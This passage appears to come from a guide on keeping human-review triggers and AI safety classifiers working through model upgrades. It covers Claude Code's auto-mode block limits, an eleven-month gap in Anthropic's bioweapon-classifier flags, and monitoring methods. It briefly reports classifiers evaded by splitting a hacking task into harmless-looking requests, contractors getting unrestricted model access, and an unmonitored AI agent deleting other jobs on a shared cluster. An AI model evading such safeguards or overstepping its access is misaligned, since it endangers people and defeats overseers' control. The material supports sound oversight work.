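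### Three blocks in a row

The number of blocks depends on what Claude tries to do as well as on the classifier, so a user who switches to a new model can get more escalations even if the classifier stays the same.

Arantic's *auto mode*, an unofficial guide, explains that any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks. The rule therefore works like the delay timer on an industrial alarm, so the run-length formula applies. If each harmless action has an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, three blocks in a row occur about once in 15.7 million actions. If a new model proposes actions that the classifier blocks twice as often, the rate rises about eightfold, to once in about 2 million actions.

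Real blocks are unlikely to be independent, because Claude is usually still pursuing the same goal when it tries again, so the table uses the formula for correlated readings. Its rates are invented, for a company whose agents take 100,000 actions a day.

| Model | Blocked after an allowed action | Blocked after a block | Escalations per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5% | 10% | about 5 |
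| New model, more first blocks | 1% | 10% | about 10 |
| New model, more repeated blocks | 0.5% | 20% | about 20 |
| New model, more of both | 1% | 20% | about 40 |

Escalations again increase eightfold if both rates double, but they only double if the first rate alone does. A company therefore cannot predict the effect of an upgrade from the total number of blocks alone, and also needs to know how the new model reacts to a block.

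The trigger can also fire less often for the same reason. If a new model is better at finding an acceptable alternative and the chance of a repeated block falls from 10% to 5%, escalations drop from about five a day to about one. The model may still propose just as many dangerous actions on its first attempt, which would be visible in a log of every block but not in a count of escalations.

Waiting for three blocks does less harm than delaying a gas alarm, because the classifier has already stopped each of the three actions. The greater weakness is that the classifier sometimes misses dangerous actions. If it has an independent 17% chance of missing each one, it will block three in a row only 57% of the time.

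### Twenty blocks in a session

Whether a session reaches the limit of 20 blocks depends on its length as well as on the block rate. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session of 2,500 harmless actions has ten false blocks on average. If false blocks are independent, about 0.3% of such sessions reach 20. That share rises to 53% if the block rate doubles, or if sessions become twice as long with the same model and classifier. The increase would be smaller if false blocks came in clusters.

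Auto mode is partly meant to allow longer sessions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. In a long session, an agent may routinely reach a limit that only a malfunctioning agent would have reached in a short one. According to Arantic, users cannot change either limit. A limit on blocks per 1,000 actions would not tighten as sessions grew longer.

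Few sessions now come close to either limit. At Gusto, one of the companies using auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had any blocks. But some blocks are now unrelated to risk. Anthropic has begun moving the check to its own servers, and Claude Code also blocks an action when the server returns no verdict, for example because the check timed out. A company that tracks blocks would need to count these separately, or it could mistake server delays for risky behavior by the model.

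An escalation is useful only if the user then examines the action Claude proposes. Users approve 97% of ordinary prompts and may approve an escalated one too. But they don't approve everything automatically, since they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. Anthropic does not report how often users approve the action they are asked about after three blocks.

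## Eleven months in which a classifier's flags reached nobody

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not protect the platforms where the company collects human feedback. Contractors on such platforms talk to AI models and rate the answers, and developers use the ratings in training. A setting meant for internal use had stopped the classifiers from blocking conversations there and the system from recording flags, so no flags reached a reviewer.

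Anthropic disclosed the gap on 14 August 2026 in its *Risk Report* (2026), in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

### What the setting turned off

Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that about 50,000 people used the platforms during the gap and generated around 133 million exchanges, nearly 400,000 a day. Most users could talk freely with a model instead of only rating a fixed set of answers.

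Some people have good reasons to work without the blocks. For example, a researcher can't measure what a model knows about dangerous germs if a classifier keeps stopping the answers. Anthropic says in its plan for these safeguards that it gives some users access to models whose output the classifiers don't restrict.

Turning off the log is harder to justify, because logging doesn't interfere with anyone's test. Someone may have wanted to keep the staff's own experiments from cluttering the review queue, but the system could have logged those flags without sending them to reviewers, so that anyone could count them later.

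Constantin writes both that the classifiers did not run on this traffic and that the system failed to record traffic they had flagged. Reviewers would have received nothing in either case, but an engineer looking for the fault would need to know which happened. If the classifiers were scoring messages and the system was discarding the results, a check that the classifiers were running would have found no problem.

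### Reading eleven months of conversations

Anthropic discovered the gap only in April 2026, according to a Russian news report by Darth Sahara (2026), *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия*. There were no recorded flags from this traffic, so something else must have led the company to the gap.

To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people had sent on the platforms during the gap and look for harmful biological content. Sonnet 5 marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

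| Source of the transcript | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | 63% |
| Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers | 378 | 32% |
| Everyone else | 62 | 5% |

People then read the remaining 62 and found none in which a model had given an attacker usable help, according to *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* (2026).

Having a model read every exchange was much better than having people read a sample. If people had read 3,000 random exchanges and found no misuse, they could have been 95% confident only that it occurred in fewer than about one exchange in 1,000, which would still allow for 133,000 harmful exchanges.

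The check was possible only because Anthropic still had the transcripts. Under the 30-day limit on Fable 5 traffic, a gap of the same length would have left only the last month to check, about 9% of the conversations.

### What Anthropic could not learn from the transcripts

Sonnet 5 can miss things too. If it caught 80% of the conversations that deserved a closer look, it found 62 and missed about 16. The missed ones would probably look different from the 62, because careful people disguise dangerous requests. Sonnet 5 also read only what people wrote, not the models' answers, so a series of innocent-looking questions could have drawn out something harmful without being flagged. The testers who got an exploit out of Fable 5.1 split up their task in much the same way.

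The 378 red-teaming transcripts are the hardest to interpret. A red-teamer's job is to ask dangerous questions, but that doesn't establish what every red-teamer wanted the answers for. Constantin describes a footnote in which Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Reading the transcripts more closely might not reveal intent, because an honest tester and a malicious one could type the same words.

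The conclusion about harm also rests on Anthropic's own investigation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, was an external reviewer of part of the August report. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the risk from AI models that act against their developers' intentions, but not the section on biological weapons. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report.

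### Why an empty queue raised no suspicion

An empty review queue looks the same whether there is nothing to find or nothing is being sent. The amiodarone reminders in Boston had at least declined from an earlier level, but the feedback platforms had no earlier level because the setting was in force from the month Anthropic first released models with these safeguards. A graph of flags from the platforms would have been flat at zero throughout.

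The people reading flags may also have handled flags from Anthropic's other products. If so, they would still have had plenty to read, and they could have noticed the missing flags only by checking the sources in their queue against a list of every source that should have been there.

Someone with such a list could also have worked out how long a silence ought to last. If flags arrive independently at an average rate of *λ* a day, the chance of seeing none for *t* days is:

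chance of silence = *e*^(−*λt*)

This falls to 1% after about 4.6/*λ* days. The first three rows below use the counts from Sonnet 5's check as a rough guide to what a working system might have sent. The last row is for a classifier that also flags one harmless exchange in every 10,000.

| Flags expected in eleven months | Average per day | Silence with a 1% chance of occurring |
|---|---|---|
| 62 (excluding staff and red-teaming) | 0.2 | 25 days |
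| 440 (excluding staff only) | 1.3 | 3.5 days |
| 1,197 (everyone) | 3.6 | 31 hours |
| 13,300 (mostly false positives) | 40 | 3 hours |

Even at the lowest rate, a month of silence would have been good reason to investigate. Real flags come in clusters, because a red-teaming exercise can produce dozens in an afternoon and then none for weeks. The true waiting times would therefore be longer, but still much shorter than eleven months.

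False positives are useful here because they show that flags are reaching reviewers. A large service with an imperfect classifier should never have an empty queue for long. As classifiers improve, there is less of this evidence. If nearly all flags are false, cutting false positives by 85% means that an empty queue takes nearly seven times as long to become suspicious. For a trigger that should fire only once or twice a year, an empty queue is almost no evidence either way, and someone has to send test cases through the trigger to find out whether it works.

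### The setting as a suppressed alarm

Anthropic's setting did the same job as the driller's off switch at Pryor Trust, so the same four conditions apply to it: a record, an owner, an expiry and another way to detect the danger.

It failed the first because it removed the record along with the block. The rig's data system had at least kept a log, but Anthropic had to create the missing flags afterwards with a different model, which may not have marked the same conversations as the original classifiers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, thezvi argues that disabling any of the company's internal monitors should set off a loud alarm. Such an alarm would have helped here too, if it did not depend on the same setting.

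Ownership of the setting is harder to judge from outside. The setting was limited to internal use, but it also applied to traffic from contractors. Anthropic's staff and the contractors used the same systems, which may be how a setting that suited staff came to cover contractors too. An owner would have needed to check who was using the exemption as well as whether it was still needed. "Internal" could mean people the company employs or any work done on its own platforms, and only the first meaning would have excluded the contractors.

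An expiry date would have limited the damage even if nobody understood the fault. If the setting had expired every 90 days, someone would have had to renew it three times before April. The first renewal would have come after about 36 million exchanges, assuming steady traffic. Staff might have renewed it without looking, but the list of affected users would by then have included tens of thousands of people outside the company.

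In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of the protections it planned, in which careful vetting would compensate for any loosening of the classifiers. On the feedback platforms, vetting could not make up for the missing classifiers. Outside vendors did the vetting, and many of them could not have screened out even the people in Anthropic's first category of concern, those who might try to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons.

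In a separate incident that thezvi describes, a small number of contractors went beyond their permitted access by obtaining a key that let them talk to Claude Mythos Preview without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs of their conversations and judged the risk to be low.

The October 2024 plan also described several layers of protection, so that one might catch a request that got past another. These included vetting, classifiers that act during a conversation, slower monitoring afterwards and a process for responding to successful attacks. But this works only if the layers fail separately. On the feedback platforms, one setting both disabled the blocking and cut off the flags that reviewers would have needed to notice the failure.

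### From "very low" to "low"

Webull reports that Anthropic has fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low". In August it retroactively raised that rating to "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) links the revision to the disclosure of the gap.

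A risk rating can rise even when no harm has been found, because it concerns what could have happened. Suppose one person in a million would try to make a biological weapon with an AI model's help. A random group of 50,000 people would then have about a 95% chance of including no such person, so Anthropic would probably have found no attacker with or without the classifiers. The contractors were not a random group, though, since someone with that aim could have applied for the job on purpose.

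The February assessment came out while the gap was still open. That same month, Anthropic wrote that its stricter safeguards, active since May 2025, had proved feasible. *AI AgentSecurity & Supply Chain* explains that the team had left the contractors' feedback traffic out of its February report. Better tests of the classifiers would not have exposed the problem, because such tests measure accuracy, not coverage. In the opening example, suppose a tenth of all sessions, including a tenth of the real cases, came through a channel the trigger never read. The trigger would catch 81 of the 100 people who needed a reviewer instead of 90, but a test of the classifier on labelled cases would still give a sensitivity of 90%. If the channel had never been connected, the queue would have been about 4,580 cases a day from the start, and nobody would have known to expect 5,085.

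It is unclear how much the change from "very low" to "low" means because, as thezvi points out, the terms are not strictly defined. Anthropic is more concerned that similar gaps may exist elsewhere, and thezvi agrees that this is the right thing to worry about.

Other failures that thezvi describes make the concern plausible. Filters meant to remove certain transcripts from Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several model generations, and nobody noticed. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, which Anthropic discovered only when events at OpenAI prompted a large retrospective review. Anthropic caught another lapse sooner because an AI agent running without monitoring accidentally deleted other jobs on a shared computing cluster, which alerted people to it. A classifier that sends no flags does no visible damage, so its failure is harder to notice.

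## What the cases share and how to design a trigger that lasts

Reviewers usually complained within weeks when a trigger sent them too many cases, but a trigger that stopped sending cases could stay broken for years because nobody had a reason to complain.

| Case | What changed | Effect on the trigger | How people noticed | How late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milford Haven refinery | Slower pumps on a drum, then a storm | Flood | Explosion | Years after the pump change |
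| Pryor Trust well | The crew stopped drilling but kept the drilling alarms | Changed meaning, then silence once drillers turned the alarms off | Blowout | About 14 hours |
| Sepsis alerts in 24 US hospitals | Patients were sicker on average | Flood | Nurses at one hospital complained | Weeks |
| All reminders at a Boston hospital | Software upgrade | Flood | Users complained | Immediately |
| Thyroid reminder, same hospital | New drug code | Slow decline | By chance, in a demonstration | 39 months |
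| Lead-test reminder, same hospital | Two stray conditions in the rule | Silence | Researchers graphed the alerts | 850 days |
| Paper reviews by Claude Opus | New model version | Flood, in an experiment | A researcher gave both versions the same papers | Not applicable |
| Biology fallbacks on Claude Fable 5 | Retrained classifier | About 85% fewer flags | Anthropic announced it | Same day |
| Anthropic's feedback platforms | An internal setting also covered contractors | Silence | Anthropic found the gap with no flags to point to it | 11 months |

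The difference between floods and silences is probably larger than the table shows, because the table can include only the silences that somebody eventually found.

### Which alarm practices carry over

Several practices from chemical plants would have helped in these cases. If the Boston hospital had kept a record of what each reminder depended on, whoever changed the drug code could have seen that the thyroid reminder relied on it. An expiry date on the feedback platforms' setting would have forced someone at Anthropic to reconsider it.

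The industry's numbers don't apply to conversation review. A plant limits alarms to about ten in ten minutes because the drum keeps filling while the operator reads. A flagged conversation can wait in a queue, so a review team should measure the wait instead. Suppose the team in the opening example can read 5,085 cases a day and a new classifier starts sending 10,080. After five days, 24,975 cases are waiting, which is nearly five days' work. That delay may be tolerable for a breach of commercial terms, but not when a user may be planning suicide.

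An engineer can also use a drum's volume and the flow through it to calculate when its alarm should sound. No such calculation exists for a classifier's score, so the threshold has to come from cases people have labelled, and even experts with a scoring guide disagree about some of them. Before a team blames a new classifier for errors, it should have two people label some of the same cases to learn how many of the errors are really disagreements between reviewers.

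Some users try to avoid setting off the alarm, unlike gas in a well. Testers got past Fable 5.1's classifiers by splitting a hacking task into harmless-looking requests, without any upstream change. A review trigger can therefore get worse even when everything the team controls stays the same. Selecting some cases for review at random makes it harder for anyone to be sure of avoiding it.

An AI developer's customers often get no warning of a new classifier, so their management of change has to begin with detecting the change. But an AI team can give two systems the same conversation and compare the results, whereas a plant cannot rerun a storm to see how a new alarm system would have performed.

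### Define the trigger by the harm and the response

A rule that sends every refusal to a human reviewer depends on how one model behaves. A more durable rule would send any session in which a user may be planning violence, so that the reviewer can decide within an hour whether to suspend the account or call emergency services. Refusals are then just one kind of evidence, which the team can replace when a new model refuses less often.

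The written entry for each trigger should name the harm, the reviewer's possible actions, the deadline and the person responsible. It should also list every model, classifier and policy that the signal depends on, and estimate how many reviews are worth doing to catch one real case. A flag belongs in another queue if the right response is a letter from the legal department, as it might be for a flag about building competing AI models.

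OpenAI applies part of this test to its customers. In November 2026 it released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. According to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026), an organisation gets access only if it has a way to review flagged images and report them to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

### Log the score and what produced it

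For each case, the log should record the raw score, the threshold, the versions of the model and classifier, the instructions they received, and the reviewer's decision. If it records only whether the case was flagged, no one can later try a different threshold on those cases.

Guo's experiment with AI reviewers shows how much information a coarse label can lose. The twenty models gave one of the two middle ratings in 473 of 475 reviews. On papers with known decisions, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted papers from rejected ones no better than chance, while its percentile estimates placed a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 66% of the time.

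The log also needs to distinguish a case that was checked and found safe from one that was never checked. OpenAI's moderation guide warns that a failed check can return an error instead of a score. If a developer submits an image without text, the model returns 0 for every category it can assess only in text, including harassment and hate. A trigger that treats those zeros as evidence of safety would pass a hateful image.

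Version names don't always show when a model or its classifiers have changed. Developers call OpenAI's moderation model as "omni-moderation-latest", which doesn't identify a version, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5's classifiers without renaming the model. A team can detect such changes by sending the same few hundred harmless requests through the live system every night. If 40 of 200 biology questions normally cause a fallback and one night only six do, something upstream has changed.

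### Run the old and new systems on the same cases

A replay set gives a team its first estimate of what an update will do. The team should run the old system on it twice, because the difference between those runs shows how much results vary without any update. The set should contain ordinary and borderline cases as well as obvious ones, since obvious cases can exaggerate the effect of an upgrade.

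Public cases can also mislead, because a new model may have learned them in training. Guo found that Claude Opus 5.5 named the first author of 27 published papers from their titles alone, with no wrong names. Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it reported recognising, when about five acceptances were expected. A replay set drawn from a team's own private queue is less likely to have this problem.

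The replay set cannot represent this week's users, so the next step is a parallel run. The old trigger keeps supplying the review queue while the new one scores the same live sessions without affecting them. In the opening example, reviewers would confirm 90 real cases on the first day, and the team would see from the log that the new classifier had flagged only 60 of them. Detecting this fall in sensitivity would require no extra review. The team would also need to review any cases that only the new classifier flagged, to find real cases the old one missed. Neither step would reveal cases that both classifiers miss.

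OpenAI made a similar comparison for its image classifier in a model card (OpenAI, 2026), a report on how the classifier works and how well it performs, including tests on user uploads and tests by outside partners. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) gives the main results (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material). On images users had uploaded, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find roughly the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to be abusive, which follows from the other two figures, because the same number of abusive images among 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision.

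A developer can use a better classifier to find more cases with the same number of flags, or to find the same cases with fewer flags. Judging by these figures, OpenAI chose a version that finds the same cases with fewer flags. This saves reviewers a great deal of work looking at harmless images, but the new classifier probably won't find many abusive images that the old tool missed.

The partners' results are harder to apply to another company's queue because each measured something different. Reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were previously unknown abusive images, which measures precision. At invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures sensitivity for one kind of image.

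An overall figure can also hide a classifier's poor performance on one group. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that OpenAI's main signal caught 61.3% of abusive images of children tagged as Black and 84.5% to 90.3% of those tagged with other racial groups, so it missed images of Black children between two and a half and four times as often. Other developers don't publish such figures, so it's unclear whether their classifiers do better. A replay set needs enough labelled cases from each important group to reveal such a difference, and a team should check each group separately before switching models.

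### Refit the threshold

To refit a threshold for 90% sensitivity, for example, the team sorts the real cases in the replay set by their new scores and finds the score that 90% of them reach. With 100 real cases, the result is approximate. If 90 of them reach the threshold, the 95% confidence interval for the true sensitivity runs from about 83% to 94%. Guo concludes that any threshold on an AI reviewer's scores needs checking against human decisions for each model version.

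The team also has to decide whether the threshold should keep a score, a number of cases, or a level of risk constant.

| Type of threshold | If a new model gives every case a higher score | If twice as many people need help |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed score, such as 0.8 | The queue floods | The queue grows |
| Fixed rank or budget, such as the top 800 a day | The queue stays the same size | The queue stays the same size and may leave out more real cases |
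| Estimated risk, such as a 2% chance of being real | The queue stays the same size if the team has recalibrated the scores | The queue grows |

A fixed budget is the easiest to staff, and a model upgrade often changes the ranking of cases less than it changes their scores. But a budget can hide an emergency. In the week when COVID-19 cases first appeared near the 24 hospitals, staff there received 921 sepsis alerts a day, and five weeks later they received 1,504. If the hospitals had capped alerts at 921 a day, the count would have stayed flat, and 583 patients a day who met the old threshold would have gone without an alert.

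A real bank did something similar. Banks use software to flag transactions that may involve money laundering, and investigators decide which to report to the government. *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), describes how U.S. Bank capped the number of these alerts so that it could employ fewer investigators. The bank had about 30 investigators in 2012, when its assets exceeded $340 billion. An employee wrote that the number of alerts they worked on was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels". A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, led the bank to file 1,528 late reports on suspicious activity it had missed because of the cap. FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty for this and other violations.

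A threshold based on estimated risk depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a review. If missing one case is as bad as doing 50 reviews, the threshold is 2%. The queue can then grow in an emergency, but the scores have to be accurate probabilities. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* says that the API's scores now reflect the probability of a policy violation more accurately and will be much more consistent across future models. OpenAI still warns in its current guide that rules based on the scores may need recalibration. The scores also estimate violations of OpenAI's policy, which may differ from the harm that a customer wants its reviewers to find.

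An accurate probability can become wrong when the base rate changes. Suppose 1% of cases are real and the classifier correctly gives a certain kind of case a 20% chance of being real. If the base rate falls to 0.1% and the cases otherwise look the same, the true chance is about 2.4%. The team has to update its estimate of the base rate as well as the scores.

The most practical choice is to use a risk threshold to select cases for review and treat the team's capacity as a warning level. When more cases cross the threshold than the team can read, the excess goes into a log so that managers can see the unread cases and recognize that the team needs help. Reviewers read a random sample of the logged cases.

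### Chart the flags and the confirmed cases

A control chart plots a measurement each day and marks the range in which ordinary variation should keep it. For *n* sessions a day and a normal flag rate *p*, the usual limits are:

*p* ± 3 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

In the opening example, the limits are about 4,877 and 5,293 flags a day. Reviewers normally confirm 90 flags a day as real, and a chart of confirmed cases has limits of about 62 and 118. If variation follows a bell curve, each chart gives a false warning about once a year. The table shows how five changes would affect the two counts.

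| Change | Flags per day | Confirmed cases per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,085 | 90 | 1.8% |
| False-positive rate rises from 5% to 5.5% | 5,585 | 90 | 1.6% |
| Twice as many people need help | 5,170 | 180 | 3.5% |
| A third fewer people need help | 5,057 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 60% | 5,055 | 60 | 1.2% |
| Reviewers overlook a third of real cases | 5,085 | 60 | 1.2% |

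The two charts together can distinguish a noisier classifier from a real emergency, which the number of flags alone cannot do. But the last three rows look almost identical. In each, confirmed cases would fall just below the lower limit on a little over half of days, so the team would know only that something was wrong.

Precision needs its own chart when traffic varies, because the number of confirmed cases rises and falls with the number of sessions. But a rise in precision is not always an improvement, as the update in the opening example showed.

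Real cases come in clusters and traffic differs between weekdays and weekends, so a team should set its limits from several weeks of its own data. It should reset them after each known upstream change and otherwise leave them alone. If software had recalculated the normal level every month, the slow decline of the thyroid reminder would never have crossed a limit. Too many charts would also create false alarms. A team with 40 could expect one about every nine days.

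### Seed the system with known cases

Test cases with known answers can distinguish between the last three rows of the table. Cases sent in where users' requests arrive test the classifier and everything after it. Cases added directly to the review queue test only the reviewers. If both kinds give normal results, the most likely explanation is a fall in real users' need.

It doesn't take many test cases to detect a large drop in the trigger's sensitivity. Suppose the team sends in 20 harmful test cases a day and investigates whenever the trigger catches fewer than 15. If sensitivity is 90%, the team will get a false warning about one day in 90. If it falls to 60%, the team has an 87% chance of noticing on any given day.

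Three test cases a day through each channel are enough to check that a trigger is connected at all. A trigger that catches 90% of test cases would miss all three once in 1,000 days. This test would probably have revealed the gap on Anthropic's feedback platforms within a day.

Seeded cases measure sensitivity only to harms the team already knows about. The team has to label the test cases in its own records so that nobody bans or reports a user who doesn't exist. In some fields, teams can't use seeded cases at all. OpenAI tells developers never to submit known child sexual abuse material to its moderation models, and possessing such images is a crime in most countries. OpenAI could test its image classifier on past cases only because the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children gave it controlled access to them.

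### Read some of what the trigger left out

An audit sample can find missed cases that nobody thought to seed, but a purely random sample is expensive. After the update in the opening example lowers sensitivity to 60%, 40 real cases a day lie among about 99,200 unflagged sessions. The number of reviews *n* needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one is:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 40/99,200) ≈ 7,400

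At two minutes each, those reviews would take one reviewer about 31 working days. Finding one missed case would not show that sensitivity had fallen, because the original classifier also missed ten a day. In 20,000 random reviews, the team could expect to find about two missed cases under the original classifier and eight under the new one, a large enough difference to tell the two classifiers apart most of the time.

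Banks have a cheaper method called below-threshold testing, in which investigators read a sample of alerts that fell just short of the threshold. U.S. Bank did this from 2007 until April 2012. According to FinCEN, its staff found in November 2011 that an average of 50% of the transactions reviewed this way over the previous year had led to a suspicious activity report.

Such a high figure shows that the threshold was in the wrong place. If missing a real case is as bad as doing 50 reviews, about 2% of the cases just below a well-set threshold should be real. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank stopped the testing instead. A team can make it harder to stop testing for this reason by deciding in advance what result will lower the threshold, and by giving the audit to someone who doesn't run the trigger. The bank had the manager of its monitoring software prepare the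 checks on that software, even though its regulator had asked for an independent review.

In the opening example, suppose 30 of the 40 missed cases are among the 1,000 sessions with scores just below the threshold. Reviewing about 100 of those sessions at random would then give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case.

| Where reviewers look | Sessions per day | Real cases among them | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one |
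|---|---|---|---|
| All unflagged sessions | about 99,200 | 40 | about 7,400 |
| Sessions that only the old classifier flagged, in a parallel run | about 4,280 | 30 | about 425 |
| The 1,000 just below the threshold | 1,000 | 30 | about 100 |
| All other unflagged sessions | about 98,200 | 10 | about 29,400 |

The second row assumes that the old classifier flagged everything the new one flags. If the old trigger still supplies the queue, reviewers are already reading those sessions, so the search requires no extra reviewing.

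If reviewers read 100 of the 1,000 sessions just below the threshold every day for ten days, they should find about 30 real cases, or 3%. That is above the 2% at which a review is worthwhile, so the team should lower the threshold. If it includes all 1,000, the queue grows from 809 to 1,809 cases, of which 90 are real. The original trigger needed a queue of 5,085 to catch as many, so the new classifier was better, but the team had set its threshold too high.

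Reviewers who read only sessions near the threshold would still miss a disguised request with a very low score, so part of the sample should come from everywhere else. If they also read 100 of the other 98,200 sessions each day for ten days, they have only about a 10% chance of finding a real case. If they do find one, it represents about 982 sessions over the ten days, which raises the estimate of missed cases from 30 a day to 128. An estimate that depends so heavily on one case is unreliable, but the case is still a reason to look for similar ones.

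The sample should also cover cases that a rule suppressed for reasons other than a low score. U.S. Bank blocked new alerts on an account for 90 days after an earlier alert, however suspicious the account's activity became. A limited review of three of its alert rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Tests just below the threshold would not have revealed these alerts.

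### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Refitting by hand leaves a trigger with the wrong threshold until someone notices a change. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a way to adjust continuously. It starts from a method that uses past errors to decide how wide a range a prediction needs to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. The paper's version changes the range after every prediction.

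For a review trigger, the equivalent would be a target *a* for the share of real cases it may miss, such as 10%. The current setting *a*ₜ determines the threshold. If it is 0.1, the threshold is the score that 10% of known real cases fall below. After each new real case, the setting changes:

*a*ₜ₊₁ = *a*ₜ + *g* × (*a* − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the trigger missed the case and 0 if it caught it, and *g* is the step size. Gibbs and Candès used a step size of 0.005 in their experiments. With a target of 0.1, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0045, which makes the trigger send more cases, and a catch raises it by 0.0005. Nine catches cancel one miss, so the setting stops drifting only when the trigger misses one real case in ten. The rule works regardless of what causes the errors, so it can respond to an unannounced upstream change.

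They prove that after *T* cases the average miss rate differs from the target by no more than:

(max(*a*₁, 1 − *a*₁) + *g*) / (*g* × *T*)

With a starting setting of 0.1 and a step of 0.005, this is 181/*T*. At 100 real cases a day, the rule would need 181 days to guarantee an average within one percentage point of the target, although it could reach that range sooner. A step of 0.05 shortens this to 19 days, but a single miss then lowers the setting by 4.5 percentage points, and the queue size fluctuates.

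Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock prices, where the right answer is known every day. During the 2008 financial crisis, ranges with a fixed setting often missed the true volatility of shares in the mortgage company Fannie Mae, while the adaptive ranges' coverage stayed close to the 90% target.

Review teams lack that feedback because reviewers normally label only the cases the trigger flagged. The rule therefore never records a miss and keeps raising the setting. In the opening example, the 90 cases confirmed on the first day would raise the setting from 10% to 14.5%. If the setting matched the true miss rate, the trigger's sensitivity would halve about every two weeks.

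Later versions don't remove this problem. The 2021 paper's guarantee about accuracy over short periods assumes that nobody refits the underlying model, so it doesn't cover upgrades. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) drops that assumption. But the algorithms in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) still receive the true answer before each update.

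An audit sample can supply the missing labels, but it makes the setting somewhat less stable. If reviewers read one in ten of the sessions just below the threshold, each missed case they find has to count as ten and lowers the setting by 4.5 percentage points at once. A missed case from the rest of the traffic would have to count as 982, which would lower the setting to its minimum. It is therefore safer to let the rule propose a new threshold and have a person approve it.

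### Keep a way back

Before switching to a new trigger, the team should write down which results would make it switch back, such as catching fewer than 15 of 20 test cases or taking more than a day to review urgent cases. It also needs to save the old classifier, threshold and instructions together. Restoring only the old threshold would apply it to the new classifier's scores, the same mistake as installing the second sepsis model in a hospital but keeping the first one's threshold.

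Sometimes a team can't or shouldn't go back to the old classifier. The developer may have withdrawn it, or may have replaced it to close a known gap, as Anthropic did with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier in July. The team then has to rely on things it controls, such as its own threshold or classifier, or a larger random sample.

A temporary budget can help in the first few days after an update. In the opening example, the team could lower the new classifier's threshold until the queue is back to 5,085 cases. That queue would include the 1,000 sessions that had been just below the threshold, so it would contain at least 90 of the 100 real cases, and reviewers would have no more to read than before the update. The team could then refit the threshold without missing more people in the meantime. This works only if the developer supplies scores. A customer that receives only a yes-or-no flag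 can't lower the threshold, and would have to find the missing cases with its own classifier or by random sampling.
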